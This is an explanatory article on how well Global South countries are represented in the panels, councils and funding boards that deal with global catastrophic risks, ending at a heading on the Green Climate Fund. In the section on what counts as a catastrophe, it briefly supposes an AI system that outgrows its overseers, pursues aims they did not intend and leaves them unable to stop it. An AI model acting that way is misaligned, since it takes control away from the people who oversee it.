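# Global South representation in planning and funding for global catastrophic risks

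## Who assesses, plans for and pays for global catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Responsibility for these risks is divided among governments, United Nations agencies, scientific panels, companies and private donors, and a few rich countries have mostly run the work. Most of the people a global catastrophe would reach live in the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Many reformers want to give these countries more seats on the panels, councils and boards that deal with the risks. How much influence a seat brings depends on the body's powers and on what its members are able to do within it.

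### What counts as a global catastrophe

The definition goes back to Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who also suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) recounts how others have since changed the threshold. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set it at a tenth of the world's population. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

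These thresholds are fairly arbitrary, but the choice has consequences. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the usual count and perhaps 20 million by the highest estimates. That could make it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's number, and it leaves the pandemic far short of a tenth of humanity, which today is some 800 million people. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million dead, took only 5.4 per cent. Institutions that prepare for disasters on this scale therefore have almost no past cases to learn from, and their track record comes from smaller ones. (Existential risk is a narrower term, for extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.)

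A nuclear war between two states could set cities on fire and send soot into the stratosphere, dimming the sun and ruining harvests in countries outside the conflict. An engineered pathogen could escape from a laboratory and spread too fast for governments to contain, even if they all worked together. Climate damage could grow until societies lack the resources to repair it and adapt. An AI system could become more capable than the people running it, pursue aims they did not intend, and leave them unable to stop it.

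Different institutions have developed to deal with each hazard. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) found no central body with the power to coordinate responses or look ahead for new risks. Nuclear war is mainly the responsibility of the governments and militaries that have the weapons, and the United States and Russia hold well over 90 per cent of them. The UN Security Council enforces the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its five veto-holding members are also the only five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads on pandemics. The international group that plans asteroid deflection admits only participants able to contribute to a space mission. Rhodes and Kemp found that companies and expert groups were filling the gap left by a lack of international law on AI, though governments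 have since begun to step in.

Research is similarly skewed. Sundaram and Mani searched the English-language academic literature for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of publications, compared with 3.6 per cent for southern and south-eastern Asia, 3.4 per cent for South America and 1.1 per cent for Africa. The real gap in expertise is probably smaller, because an English search for two phrases that few institutions use will miss plenty of relevant work on drought or epidemics.

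### The Global South and its edges

The American activist Carl Oglesby probably coined "Global South" in 1969 for countries he saw as politically and economically dominated by the North. In 1980, a commission under the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt published a report whose cover showed a world map with a line dividing North from South (Hogan and Patrick 2024, *A Closer Look at the Global South*). The commission admitted that its South grouped half-industrial Brazil with Chad and the Maldives. The line has still held up surprisingly well as a guide to politics. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2022 on a resolution calling for a new international economic order, countries split almost exactly along it.

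In 2023, Patrick and Huggins objected in *The Term "Global South" Is Surging. It Should Be Retired* that the phrase lumps together very different countries. Nine months later, Hogan and Patrick accepted much of that criticism but defended the term as a name for a shared grievance about who runs the world order. "Global South" seems useful as a political label but poor as a list of countries, which is why people turn to related terms with clearer criteria.

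"Developing country" is a statistical class. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, defines it in *Classifications* as covering Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Each state decides for itself whether it is classed as developing, whatever its income. The World Bank instead groups countries by income and updates the groups every July. According to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 per cent.

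*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "Global Majority" for countries in much the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as ethnic minorities. The Group of 77 (G77) is an organisation of developing countries that negotiates jointly for its members at the UN. Seventy-seven countries founded it in 1964, and it now has 134 members. These terms do not always cover the same countries. For example, Mexico is a developing country under UNCTAD's regional rule, but it is not listed under the G77 in the UNFCCC's *List of Negotiating Groups*, the official list for the UN climate talks.

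China, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies are hard to classify. The climate list places all of them under "Group of 77 and China", and also places Singapore with the small island states. The UN's *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) classes both China and Singapore as developing economies. Yet the World Bank (2025) puts Bahrain in its high-income group, and UNCTAD's *Classifications Newsletter* (2023) has a category for "high-income developing economies". China is still an upper-middle-income country, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped*, but it also has nuclear weapons, a Security Council veto and, by Okolo and Raji's figures, 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patents, against 14.2 per cent for the United States. UNCTAD's *Classification of economies* provides for separate totals for developing economies without China, because China can dominate the combined figures.

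The number of Southern members on a panel is of little use without knowing which countries they come from. A panel on AI risk could fill three Southern seats with nationals of China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and meet its quota without including anyone from a poor country. Some analysts speak of a "South of the global South", meaning smaller and poorer states whose position relative to China and India is roughly that of the South relative to the North. Burundi's output per person is $259, under 4 per cent of Colombia's.

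### What a panel can do and what needs a board

Governing a risk involves, at least, assessing it, planning a response, allocating money and making rules. An advisory body is a panel or council that reports or recommends but cannot bind anyone or spend money. It can assess risks and draft plans for others to adopt.

When a disease crosses borders, the WHO's Emergency Committee advises the Director-General, who decides whether the outbreak is an international emergency. The declaration leads to recommendations that no state has to follow. But by custom the Director-General follows the committee's advice, so its members have more influence than their formal powers suggest.

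Risk assessments can also influence funding. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century at about 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani responded in 2022 that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption could be as high as 1 in 6, and that estimates like Ord's make volcanoes a lower priority for funding. The two figures describe different events, since an eruption could do enormous harm without ending humanity's prospects. But the concern about funding is reasonable, and it gives people a reason to care who sits on the panels that produce such estimates.

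A fund's money goes where its allocating board votes to send it. A panel can recommend a vaccine stockpile for West Africa, but nobody buys the doses until someone with a budget agrees. Only states, or a body to which they have given legal power, such as the Security Council, can make binding rules. Even binding rules may be poorly followed or poorly resourced. The International Health Regulations are legally binding, but many countries have applied them only in part or ignored them. Rhodes and Kemp counted around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million supporting the treaty against chemical weapons, while the treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people.

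### Representation and tokenism

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. Formal representation concerns how someone got the position and who can hold them to account for it. Descriptive representation means that the representative comes from the group, looks like it or shares its experience. Substantive representation means acting for the group and advancing its interests. Symbolic representation depends on whether the group accepts the person as standing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* pairs these senses with separate tests, and much of the disagreement over whether someone is a good representative comes from people applying different tests.

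If a pandemic panel's secretariat appoints an epidemiologist from Ghana in a personal capacity, as an individual expert and not as her government's delegate, she has almost no formal tie to Ghanaians, because nobody in Ghana chose her or can recall her. Geographic balance, the rule or aim that members come from across the world's regions, is a descriptive test, so she still counts towards it. Meeting that test does not mean she gets anything for Ghana. By contrast, governments can appoint and replace a diplomat in a constituency seat, which a group of countries or organisations shares, but he may resemble few of the people he speaks for.

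The inability to recall representatives may matter less than it seems. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argues that sanctions often fail, and that it can work better to choose representatives who already share the aims of the people they represent and then expect them to explain their decisions. This approach depends heavily on who chooses the representatives.

Tokenism means giving a group visible places without the power, information or support to change outcomes. The classic account is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), by an adviser on American urban programmes. It arranges residents' involvement on eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials only pretend to involve people. The next three (informing, consultation and placation) are degrees of tokenism. People may hear, speak and finally advise, but officials keep the right to decide.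 On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents share the decisions or take them over.

Arnstein's cases show that residents' influence depended on having their own experts and a right to review plans, not just on having seats. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Several black representatives pointed out that four would go to the white district and two to theirs. A city official responded with a long technical explanation about costs per square foot. Most of the residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation held only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but it also had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. No plan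 could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and resolved any disagreement through negotiation. Arnstein classed the Philadelphia arrangement as partnership.

Applying Arnstein's ladder beyond city government requires some care. Arnstein warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that in practice there might be 150 rungs. The government of India has more power than a tenant in Providence. An adviser on a scientific question can also have great influence without a vote, as the Emergency Committee does.

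### An invented council of twelve

Members from the Global South can hold half the seats on an advisory council and still only be consulted, which on Arnstein's ladder of participation means they can give their views but have no assurance that anyone will act on them. Suppose a group of governments sets up a twelve-member council, six of them from the Global South, to advise on feeding people after a nuclear war has darkened the sky. The secretariat, based in a Northern capital, writes the agenda, drafts the report and sends out 300 pages three days before each meeting. The agenda lists three possible sites for a grain reserve, all ports in the countries that would pay for it. The member from Bangladesh asks how long ships would need to reach Chittagong, and nobody has worked it out. The report recommends one of the three ports and notes that some members raised concerns about delivery.

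If any three members could put an item on the agenda, and the six Southern members had a budget for two analysts of their own, the analysts would model the shipping times in advance. Three members would propose a fourth option, a set of smaller regional stores, over the secretariat's objections, and the report would include it with supporting figures. The council would need an extra meeting, but the six Southern members could affect its recommendations without any change in membership.

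The governments can still ignore the report, so this is placation, though a strong form of it. Partnership would require the governments to get the council's agreement for at least some decisions. If the council voted on grain purchases by simple majority, a purchase would need seven votes. Six Southern members voting together could then block any purchase, but they would need one more vote to approve one.

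### Five questions for any body

Real panels and boards differ in the same ways as the two versions of the council, and five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who picks the members? A secretariat, a donor, a member's own government and a regional group of states will tend to choose different people, and the choice affects whom a member has to answer to afterwards.
2. What can the members decide or block? This covers votes and vetoes, and also quieter powers over the agenda and the wording of a report.
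3. What money and staff support them? Travel costs count here, as do translation, analysts and time to read the papers.
4. What changed because of them? This is the hardest to answer. A good result with Southern members in the room is weak evidence, and a draft or budget that changed after they objected is much better.
5. How long did decisions take? A slow body with Southern members proves little without a similar body to compare it with, or a record of what held it up.

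## The arguments for and against giving the Global South seats

Most recent writing on seats for the Global South concerns AI, because governments are still setting up the bodies that would govern it. According to a UN count cited in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), only 7 of the 193 member states had taken part in all seven major international AI initiatives, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. The seven were the members of the G7, as Chesterman notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). A country may have been absent because it wasn't invited or because it saw no point in joining. Most of the arguments also apply to pandemics and nuclear war, though some depend on how companies build AI.

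### Rules that leave countries out

Shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Adan argued in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that an AI governance regime covering only rich countries would probably fail unless it expanded. AI gets cheaper to build, technical knowledge spreads and many of the tools end up free online, so countries that cannot make dangerous systems today will probably be able to later. For some dangers, one country without effective rules can undo the efforts of all the others. Adan's example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs relatively little computing power. If a single government lets its researchers publish a tool that helps people make weapons, anyone can download it.

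Sceptics can accept all this as a description of the future and still argue that an agreement among the few countries that host leading AI companies would cover most of today's risk. Adan grants that this argument has merit. Chesterman narrows the group further, saying that a few firms in a few jurisdictions decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) gives four reasons why some Southern countries might matter sooner than that. Its evidence is now three years old, and some of it has held up better than the rest.

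Some of the computers used to train AI could be in the South. India's national programme had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years. By one estimate at the time, a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to host an AI supercomputer. Training a model involves little communication with its users, so it can happen far from them. A host government could demand reports on large training runs, inspect the data centres and make operators check who their customers are.

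In 2026 this still describes only a handful of countries. Okolo and Raji estimate that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and the US government uses export controls to limit who can buy advanced chips. A Southern host country would have some power over what happened within its borders, but Abungu and colleagues themselves expected American regulation to remain the main check on American companies.

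People in the South also help train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid its Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments could raise minimum wages or taxes in this industry, which would make powerful AI more expensive to build. This looks like the weakest of their claims. They admitted that the companies might just pay more, and the raters for one Anthropic study were in the United States. Developers have since made more use of feedback from other AI systems, and of tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the answer, so a strike by every rater in Nairobi would probably slow them less now than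 in 2023.

The claim about open models has held up better. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can retrain it on modest equipment and may remove its safeguards. In 2023 a team made a chatbot called Vicuna by retraining Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, and in a test judged by GPT-4 it scored 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests showed that such copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but much less of its knowledge. But the open models available for retraining have improved a great deal since then, and Chinese companies now publish powerful ones too. Chesterman recounts that the United States adopted controls on the weights of some advanced closed models in January 2025 and that the next administration declined to enforce them.

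Open models can be retrained in the Global North as well as the South, so they are a reason for wide membership in general, not specifically for Southern seats. Overseeing them also requires regulators who can find out what developers are doing, and Abungu and colleagues concede that most Southern governments have struggled to run well-resourced agencies.

Their last reason is that Southern coalitions have shaped international rules before. The G77 won consensus decision-making at UNCTAD. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India pressed rich countries to carry more of the burden, and the agreement reflects that. This is partly a warning, because Southern governments could use the same bargaining strength against limits on very powerful AI if they come to believe they need it to develop. The AI summit India hosted emphasised impact and the sharing of benefits, which gives some sign of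 India's priorities.

Chesterman's point about companies is harder to answer, because it weakens the case for giving seats to most governments, Northern ones included. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their own digital laws comply with human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect the same rights. A delegate from Brazil or Belgium who won every argument at such a meeting would still have obtained only a request to the companies.

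### Joining early and complying later

Adan also argues that countries that help to write rules now are more likely to comply with them later, and that they can object to clauses that would put others off joining. She cites two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which she says "seemingly faltered" because leaving countries out had bred mistrust.

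The failures of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement are better evidence against negotiating in secret than for giving the Global South seats. Members of the OECD, a group made up mostly of rich countries, began negotiating the investment agreement in 1995 and planned to open it to others afterwards. Campaigners published a leaked draft, the members disagreed about exceptions for themselves, and the talks collapsed in 1998 after France pulled out. The counterfeiting agreement was signed, and its negotiators included Mexico, Morocco and Singapore. The European Parliament rejected it in 2012 by 478 votes to 39, after street protests across Europe. India and China had attacked the text, but the decisive refusals in both cases came from within the rich world.

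The Paris Agreement is a more useful test. India and its allies took part in the negotiations, and under the agreement developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide cuts in emissions, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such cuts over time. Nearly every country joined, but the trade-off was weaker obligations for many of them, including India, the world's third-largest emitter. Chesterman describes a similar pattern in human rights, where states deliberately began with commitments that required little so that many would accept them. Including countries early does seem to make them more likely to join. It is less clear whether it improves compliance, since weaker rules are also easier to keep.

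Adan also describes precedents that support opponents of early inclusion. The European Union wrote its data protection law, the GDPR, for its own members, and much of the world then copied it. The plan for a global minimum tax on companies began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to cover more than 130 countries. Opponents argue that if standards spread anyway, a small group can write good ones first and invite everyone else later.

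Copying rules can cause problems that the number of adopters doesn't show. Okolo and Raji cite critics who say that European rules fit poorly in countries with different social norms and economies, and with less capacity to enforce them. A privacy law, for example, does little if the regulator has no staff. The tax deal is also an awkward example of late inclusion, because the OECD brought in most of those countries before the final agreement in 2021. Kenya and Nigeria still declined to sign, and African governments later led a campaign for a separate tax convention at the UN. This resembles Adan's expectation that countries left out by rich ones will look for another forum or patron. She mentions China's plan for an AI study group within the BRICS countries.

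A standard also spreads more easily when those who set it can withhold something others want. For example, foreign firms follow European data rules because they want European customers. For advanced AI, the nearest equivalent is the supply of chips, which only a few governments can restrict.

### Whether people trust inclusive bodies more

Inclusion might also help by making citizens more likely to see an international body as legitimate, which may make it easier for the body to raise money and get governments to comply. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested the part of this argument about citizens' views. They surveyed about 5,700 people, in nationally representative samples from Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, about the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund (IMF)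 and the UN climate convention.

The researchers randomly assigned respondents to control and treatment groups to isolate the effects of each body's features. These features were democratic, expert-led and fair qualities of the body's procedures and results. A democratic procedure, for example, gives affected people a part in making policy. Procedures and results both changed how legitimate respondents thought the bodies were, as did all three qualities. More features mattered for the IMF than for the Security Council, and the fewest mattered for the climate convention.

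*Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations?*, a summary of research on the same three bodies, suggests that people's existing beliefs probably determine their opinion of the climate convention and that reforming it is unlikely to win them over. If AI or pandemics become as politically charged as climate change, making a panel on those risks more representative may also win over few people.

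*Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) extended the work to seven organisations, including the African Union, in the same four countries. A companion chapter, *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, reports an experiment that varied four kinds of information together. Information about a body's procedures and performance had larger effects than information about its authority or purpose.

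Voters in rich countries may not see an international body as less legitimate because it can outvote their government. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States, and each respondent read about one of four hypothetical systems for governing climate change. Countries decided either by consensus or by majority vote, and the decisions took effect at home either automatically or after the national legislature ratified them. On average, neither majority voting nor automatic effect significantly changed how legitimate people found the system, even though respondents recognised that both would reduce their country's control. Among people more interested in international politics, giving the system more authority increased its perceived legitimacy.

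This suggests that rich governments have more room to accept majority voting than they may think. It does not show that Southern seats raise trust, because the experiment varied only how countries decide, not which countries take part. An earlier study by Tana Johnson, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It found that people see international bodies as less legitimate when those bodies give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. All of this evidence concerns what citizens believe, and a government can ignore a body even if its citizens like it.

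### A say for people who bear the risk

Some arguments for inclusion would hold even if inclusion did not make rules more effective. Adan argues on ethical grounds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them deeply, and that AI products from a few countries affect people everywhere. The same reasoning applies to nuclear war, because many of the people who starve afterwards could live in countries that took no part in it.

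Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, add that Southern countries may suffer more than others. They describe six dangers, the economic one in most detail. Many developing countries have grown by offering cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in services such as telemarketing and IT support. If AI can do this work for less, companies in rich countries can move it back home, and poorer countries lose their advantage. The other five dangers are deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, deeper cultural subordination and the loss of human control over AI.

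These are forecasts, some quite speculative. Myanmar is a precedent for the general worry. The share of people online there rose from under 1 per cent in 2011 to about 44 per cent in 2020. People gained information and work, but social media platforms run by companies abroad also spread hate speech that inflamed ethnic violence.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to limit. Almost any decision about energy or trade affects people in other countries, and few people think all of them should vote on it. The principle doesn't specify how much say they should have, which could range from a hearing before an advisory panel to a veto. A government that pays for a vaccine stockpile can also claim some extra control over it.

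One answer is that people's claim to seats should depend on how much harm they face and whether they can protect themselves in other ways. A Californian who dislikes how an AI company behaves can vote for politicians who will regulate it, but a Malawian cannot, and so has a stronger claim to representation in an international body. Human extinction would harm everyone about equally, but most people live in the Global South, so counting each person equally would still give it a large say.

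### What Southern experts might notice

Adan also expects Southern experts to improve decisions. Their countries supply much of the labour behind AI and have had problems with it that are rarer elsewhere. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, drew on dozens of experts from across the continent and reflects a different starting point from the EU's AI Act. As Okolo and Raji describe it, the Act sorts uses of AI by severity, from minimal to unacceptable risk, while the African strategy sorts risks by the kind of harm. One of its four groups is environmental and covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies, in a region where foreign mining and oil companies have already left considerable pollution. On nuclear weapons, South Africa has the unusual experience of having built a small arsenal and then dismantled it.

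A panel can sometimes get this knowledge without giving anyone a seat, by commissioning a study or calling a witness. But a secretariat can only commission studies of questions it has thought of. The planners of the grain reserve, for example, never asked how long ships would take to reach Chittagong. A member who can add to the agenda can raise questions that the secretariat has missed.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues more generally that diverse groups judge better. It relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually more able. The most able individuals tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places.

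Hong and Page's model supports Southern seats less directly than it seems to. Nationality is only a rough guide to how people think, and a panel could choose economists from ten countries who all trained at the same two American universities. The problem-solvers in the model also agree on what counts as a better solution and differ only in how they look for one. Governments on a risk panel often disagree about the goal, a problem the model largely leaves out.

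### Whose values define a catastrophe

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) is mainly about disagreement over goals. Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential tradition in the study of existential risk, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has built one group's idea of a good future into its definitions. The approach combines the beliefs that there is great value in humans becoming something more than human, that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible however many people that involves, and that effects on the very distant future often matter most.

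Nick Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe includes never reaching technological maturity. It therefore puts a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years, without much new technology, in the same category as one that died out in a nuclear war. The original version of this approach also gives comparatively little weight to disasters that humanity's long-term prospects would survive. An example would be a famine that killed hundreds of millions of people, most of them in poor countries, but left the world's laboratories and universities standing.

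Cremer and Kemp think few people share this outlook. Less than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and 90 per cent of the 760 respondents in a 2007 survey of transhumanists were men. Neither survey used a representative sample of the public, in the South or elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp want more research on what ordinary people think, and accept that an unusual view can still be correct.

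Defenders of the field can reply that research communities may specialise. Malaria researchers don't have to prove that most people rank malaria as the world's worst problem. If some people study extinction because they care about the distant future, others remain free to study famine, and both subjects get more research. Many people who reject the techno-utopian outlook would still be glad that someone was watching for asteroids.

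That seems right as long as the specialists only do research. Cremer and Kemp anticipate a similar defence, that these are scholars and not decision-makers, and answer that the field's political influence is growing. A UN Secretary-General's report has referred to existential risks, a British prime minister has cited Toby Ord, and a think tank has taken proposals from the field into the British government. A few very wealthy donors also fund much of the work. Once a government adopts the field's priorities, people who would have chosen different ones have good reason to want a say in setting them.

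Seats for the Global South would be only a partial remedy. Cremer and Kemp instead want researchers to separate the science of what could kill people from the ethics of which futures are worth having. The 2021 version of their paper also calls for a more diverse group of researchers and for assemblies of ordinary citizens to review policies. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a panel that considered only extinction might reach much the same conclusions regardless of its members. Membership matters more when the panel has to compare a small chance of extinction with a likely famine, or decide how much surveillance people should accept in exchange for safety.

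### Whether more members mean slower decisions

Small groups of similar countries can agree faster, and each new member brings interests that the others have to accommodate. In an emergency, people can die because of delays. Adan accepts that closed talks between great powers have a place, but she argues that an early agreement has limited value if most of the countries that eventually need to follow it had no part in making it.

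There is also reason to doubt that the number of states involved is what usually slows negotiations. Government experts at the UN have met every year since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and disputes about definitions have caused much of the delay. According to Chesterman, the more capable governments were of deploying such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. Removing the states without these weapons would have made the meetings smaller but left the most reluctant participants in place. The dispute over the UN climate panel's timetable better supports the sceptics, since some developing countries were among those resisting a faster schedule.

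Governments can also assign different stages of a decision to different groups. A few nuclear powers could agree on a hotline in private, while a wider body decides how to share food after a war. The argument that small groups decide faster is strongest when the group can carry out the whole agreement itself, and weaker when the plan needs ports, hospitals or regulators in other countries.

### Who would occupy the seats

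The arguments for inclusion support giving seats to different Southern countries. Abungu, Malonza and Adan built much of their case for Southern influence over AI on India and Singapore. Singapore ranked third on the global AI index they used, while South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd. The 2024 paper on exposure, which has the same lead author, excludes Singapore and China from the Global South. That is sensible, because its argument concerns countries with weak institutions and a dependence on cheap labour. But no country has both the computing power of Singapore, cited in the first paper, and the poverty of Burundi, cited in the second, so reformers should not combine the two as if they described one country.

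So a body has to decide what its Southern seats are for. India has a stronger claim than Malawi if the purpose is to close gaps in the rules, but Malawi may well have the stronger claim if it is to protect the people most at risk. Setting aside some seats for the poorest countries would help, as would rotating seats within regions, though whoever holds a shared seat then has to represent countries with opposing interests. On climate policy, for example, a single Southern representative would have to speak for both Saudi Arabia, which sells oil, and the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas.

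Even a well-chosen country may send someone who does not speak for its people. One of the dangers in the 2024 paper is AI that helps repressive governments stay in power. If such a government appoints the delegate, the seat goes to the regime people need protection from. The problem is milder with appointed scientists, who may have more in common with colleagues in Geneva than with farmers at home.

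The same objection applies to Northern delegates, and nobody proposes to remove them for it. Leaving a country out does not give its public a voice either. Some bodies reserve places for civil society groups. Research by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, found that people see global environmental governance as more legitimate when such groups take part. But someone still has to choose the groups, and an organisation in Nairobi with good English and a foreign grant will get a place more easily than a fishing cooperative on Lake Turkana.

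## The ozone and climate funds: equal seats on boards that allocate money

Developing countries have votes on the boards that allocate money from four international environmental funds, the oldest of which has given them votes for more than thirty years. The Multilateral Fund helps countries stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Global Environment Facility serves several environmental treaties. The Green Climate Fund pays for projects that cut emissions or help people adapt to a warmer climate, and the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage is meant to help countries after climate disasters.

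### How developing countries won half the ozone committee

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs break down the stratospheric ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most CFCs, but India and China, which had more than a third of the world's people, stayed out of the treaty. Few people in either country owned a refrigerator yet, and if hundreds of millions of families bought one that ran on CFCs, the cuts elsewhere would achieve much less. Both governments wanted money and technology before they would join.

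The United States at first opposed a new fund and then wanted the World Bank, where the largest shareholders have the most votes, to manage the money. Developing countries wanted a separate fund that they helped to run. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create a separate fund under an Executive Committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries. The World Bank and UN agencies would carry out much of the work. Governments budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised $80 million more if India and China joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

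This is probably the best historical support for Adan's argument that leaving countries out can undo a treaty. It also suggests that small countries need to negotiate as part of a bloc to win seats on that basis. Burundi could not have threatened the ozone layer by itself, but it gained a share in running the fund because developing countries negotiated together. Rich governments did not want the deal to become the norm, so the treaty describes the fund as "without prejudice" to arrangements for other environmental problems.

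The committee has seven members from each side, and the chair alternates between the sides every year under terms of reference published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme. In UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19*, governments chose Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico to represent developing countries in 2026. Ecolex (2025), a database of environmental law, lists the other seven as Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States. Under the treaty, a country's side depends on whether it counts as developing and how much of the chemicals it used per person, regardless of income. Oil-rich Kuwait therefore represents the recipients, while Kazakhstan, which is much poorer per person, sits with the donors.

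### A worked vote

Members decide by consensus if they can. If they can't, UNEP's rules of procedure for the committee require a double majority, meaning a two-thirds majority overall that includes a majority of each side.

If all 14 members vote on a disputed plan to convert air-conditioner factories in several countries, the plan needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, with at least four from each side.

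| Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, no majority of developed countries |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails, no majority of developing countries |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, short of two-thirds |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |

Brazil, Cuba, India and Mexico could block the plan even if the other ten members wanted it. So could Australia, France, Japan and the United States, or any five members drawn from both sides. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, the aim is to keep either donors or recipients from dominating.

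Only members "present and voting" count. If three donors abstained, 11 votes would remain and eight would be enough, as long as they included at least three of the four voting donors. A donor that dislikes a project but doesn't want a fight can let it through by abstaining.

Donors and developing countries can each veto a decision, but blocking a grant usually hurts the recipient more, because the money stays in the account and the factory goes on using the old chemicals. Developing countries gain most from their veto when the committee is writing rules that donors also want, such as which costs a grant can cover. Neither side can use the committee to make governments pay in more, because all the treaty's members negotiate the budget together every three years.

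By most accounts, the committee has always reached consensus and never held such a vote. The rule can still affect what members agree to, because they know what would happen if the talks failed.

### What the ozone fund bought

The Multilateral Fund pays to close factories that make the chemicals and to convert those that use them. It also trains technicians and customs officers and supports a national ozone office in each country. The fund had provided more than $3 billion by 2014, according to a UNEP record of the treaty's meeting that year. For 2024 to 2026, governments agreed on a budget of $965 million, the largest so far.

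The Montreal Protocol has been one of the most successful environmental agreements. Developing countries ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs by 2010, as the treaty required. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Equal seats were only part of the reason the ozone fund succeeded. Chemical companies had substitutes ready to sell, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Donors also pay according to an agreed scale, so the committee can roughly predict its income. Still, the United States and Cuba have both been able to vote on the fund's budget line by line, and the factories closed anyway, which is evidence against the claim that a board must favour its funders to work well.

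### Votes weighted by money at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility began as a World Bank pilot in 1991, and governments reorganised it in 1994 after developing countries objected to donor control. Its council has 32 seats: 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries and two for eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most seats represent constituencies, which may include a dozen or more countries, so a small state can go for years without anyone from its own government on the council.

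If the council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of members representing 60 per cent of participating countries and 60 per cent of contributions. Developing countries are numerous enough to block a proposal easily, while a few large donors can block one through their share of contributions, so a donor's power grows with what it gives. Under the ozone fund's rules, by contrast, Austria's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

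### Twelve seats each at the Green Climate Fund

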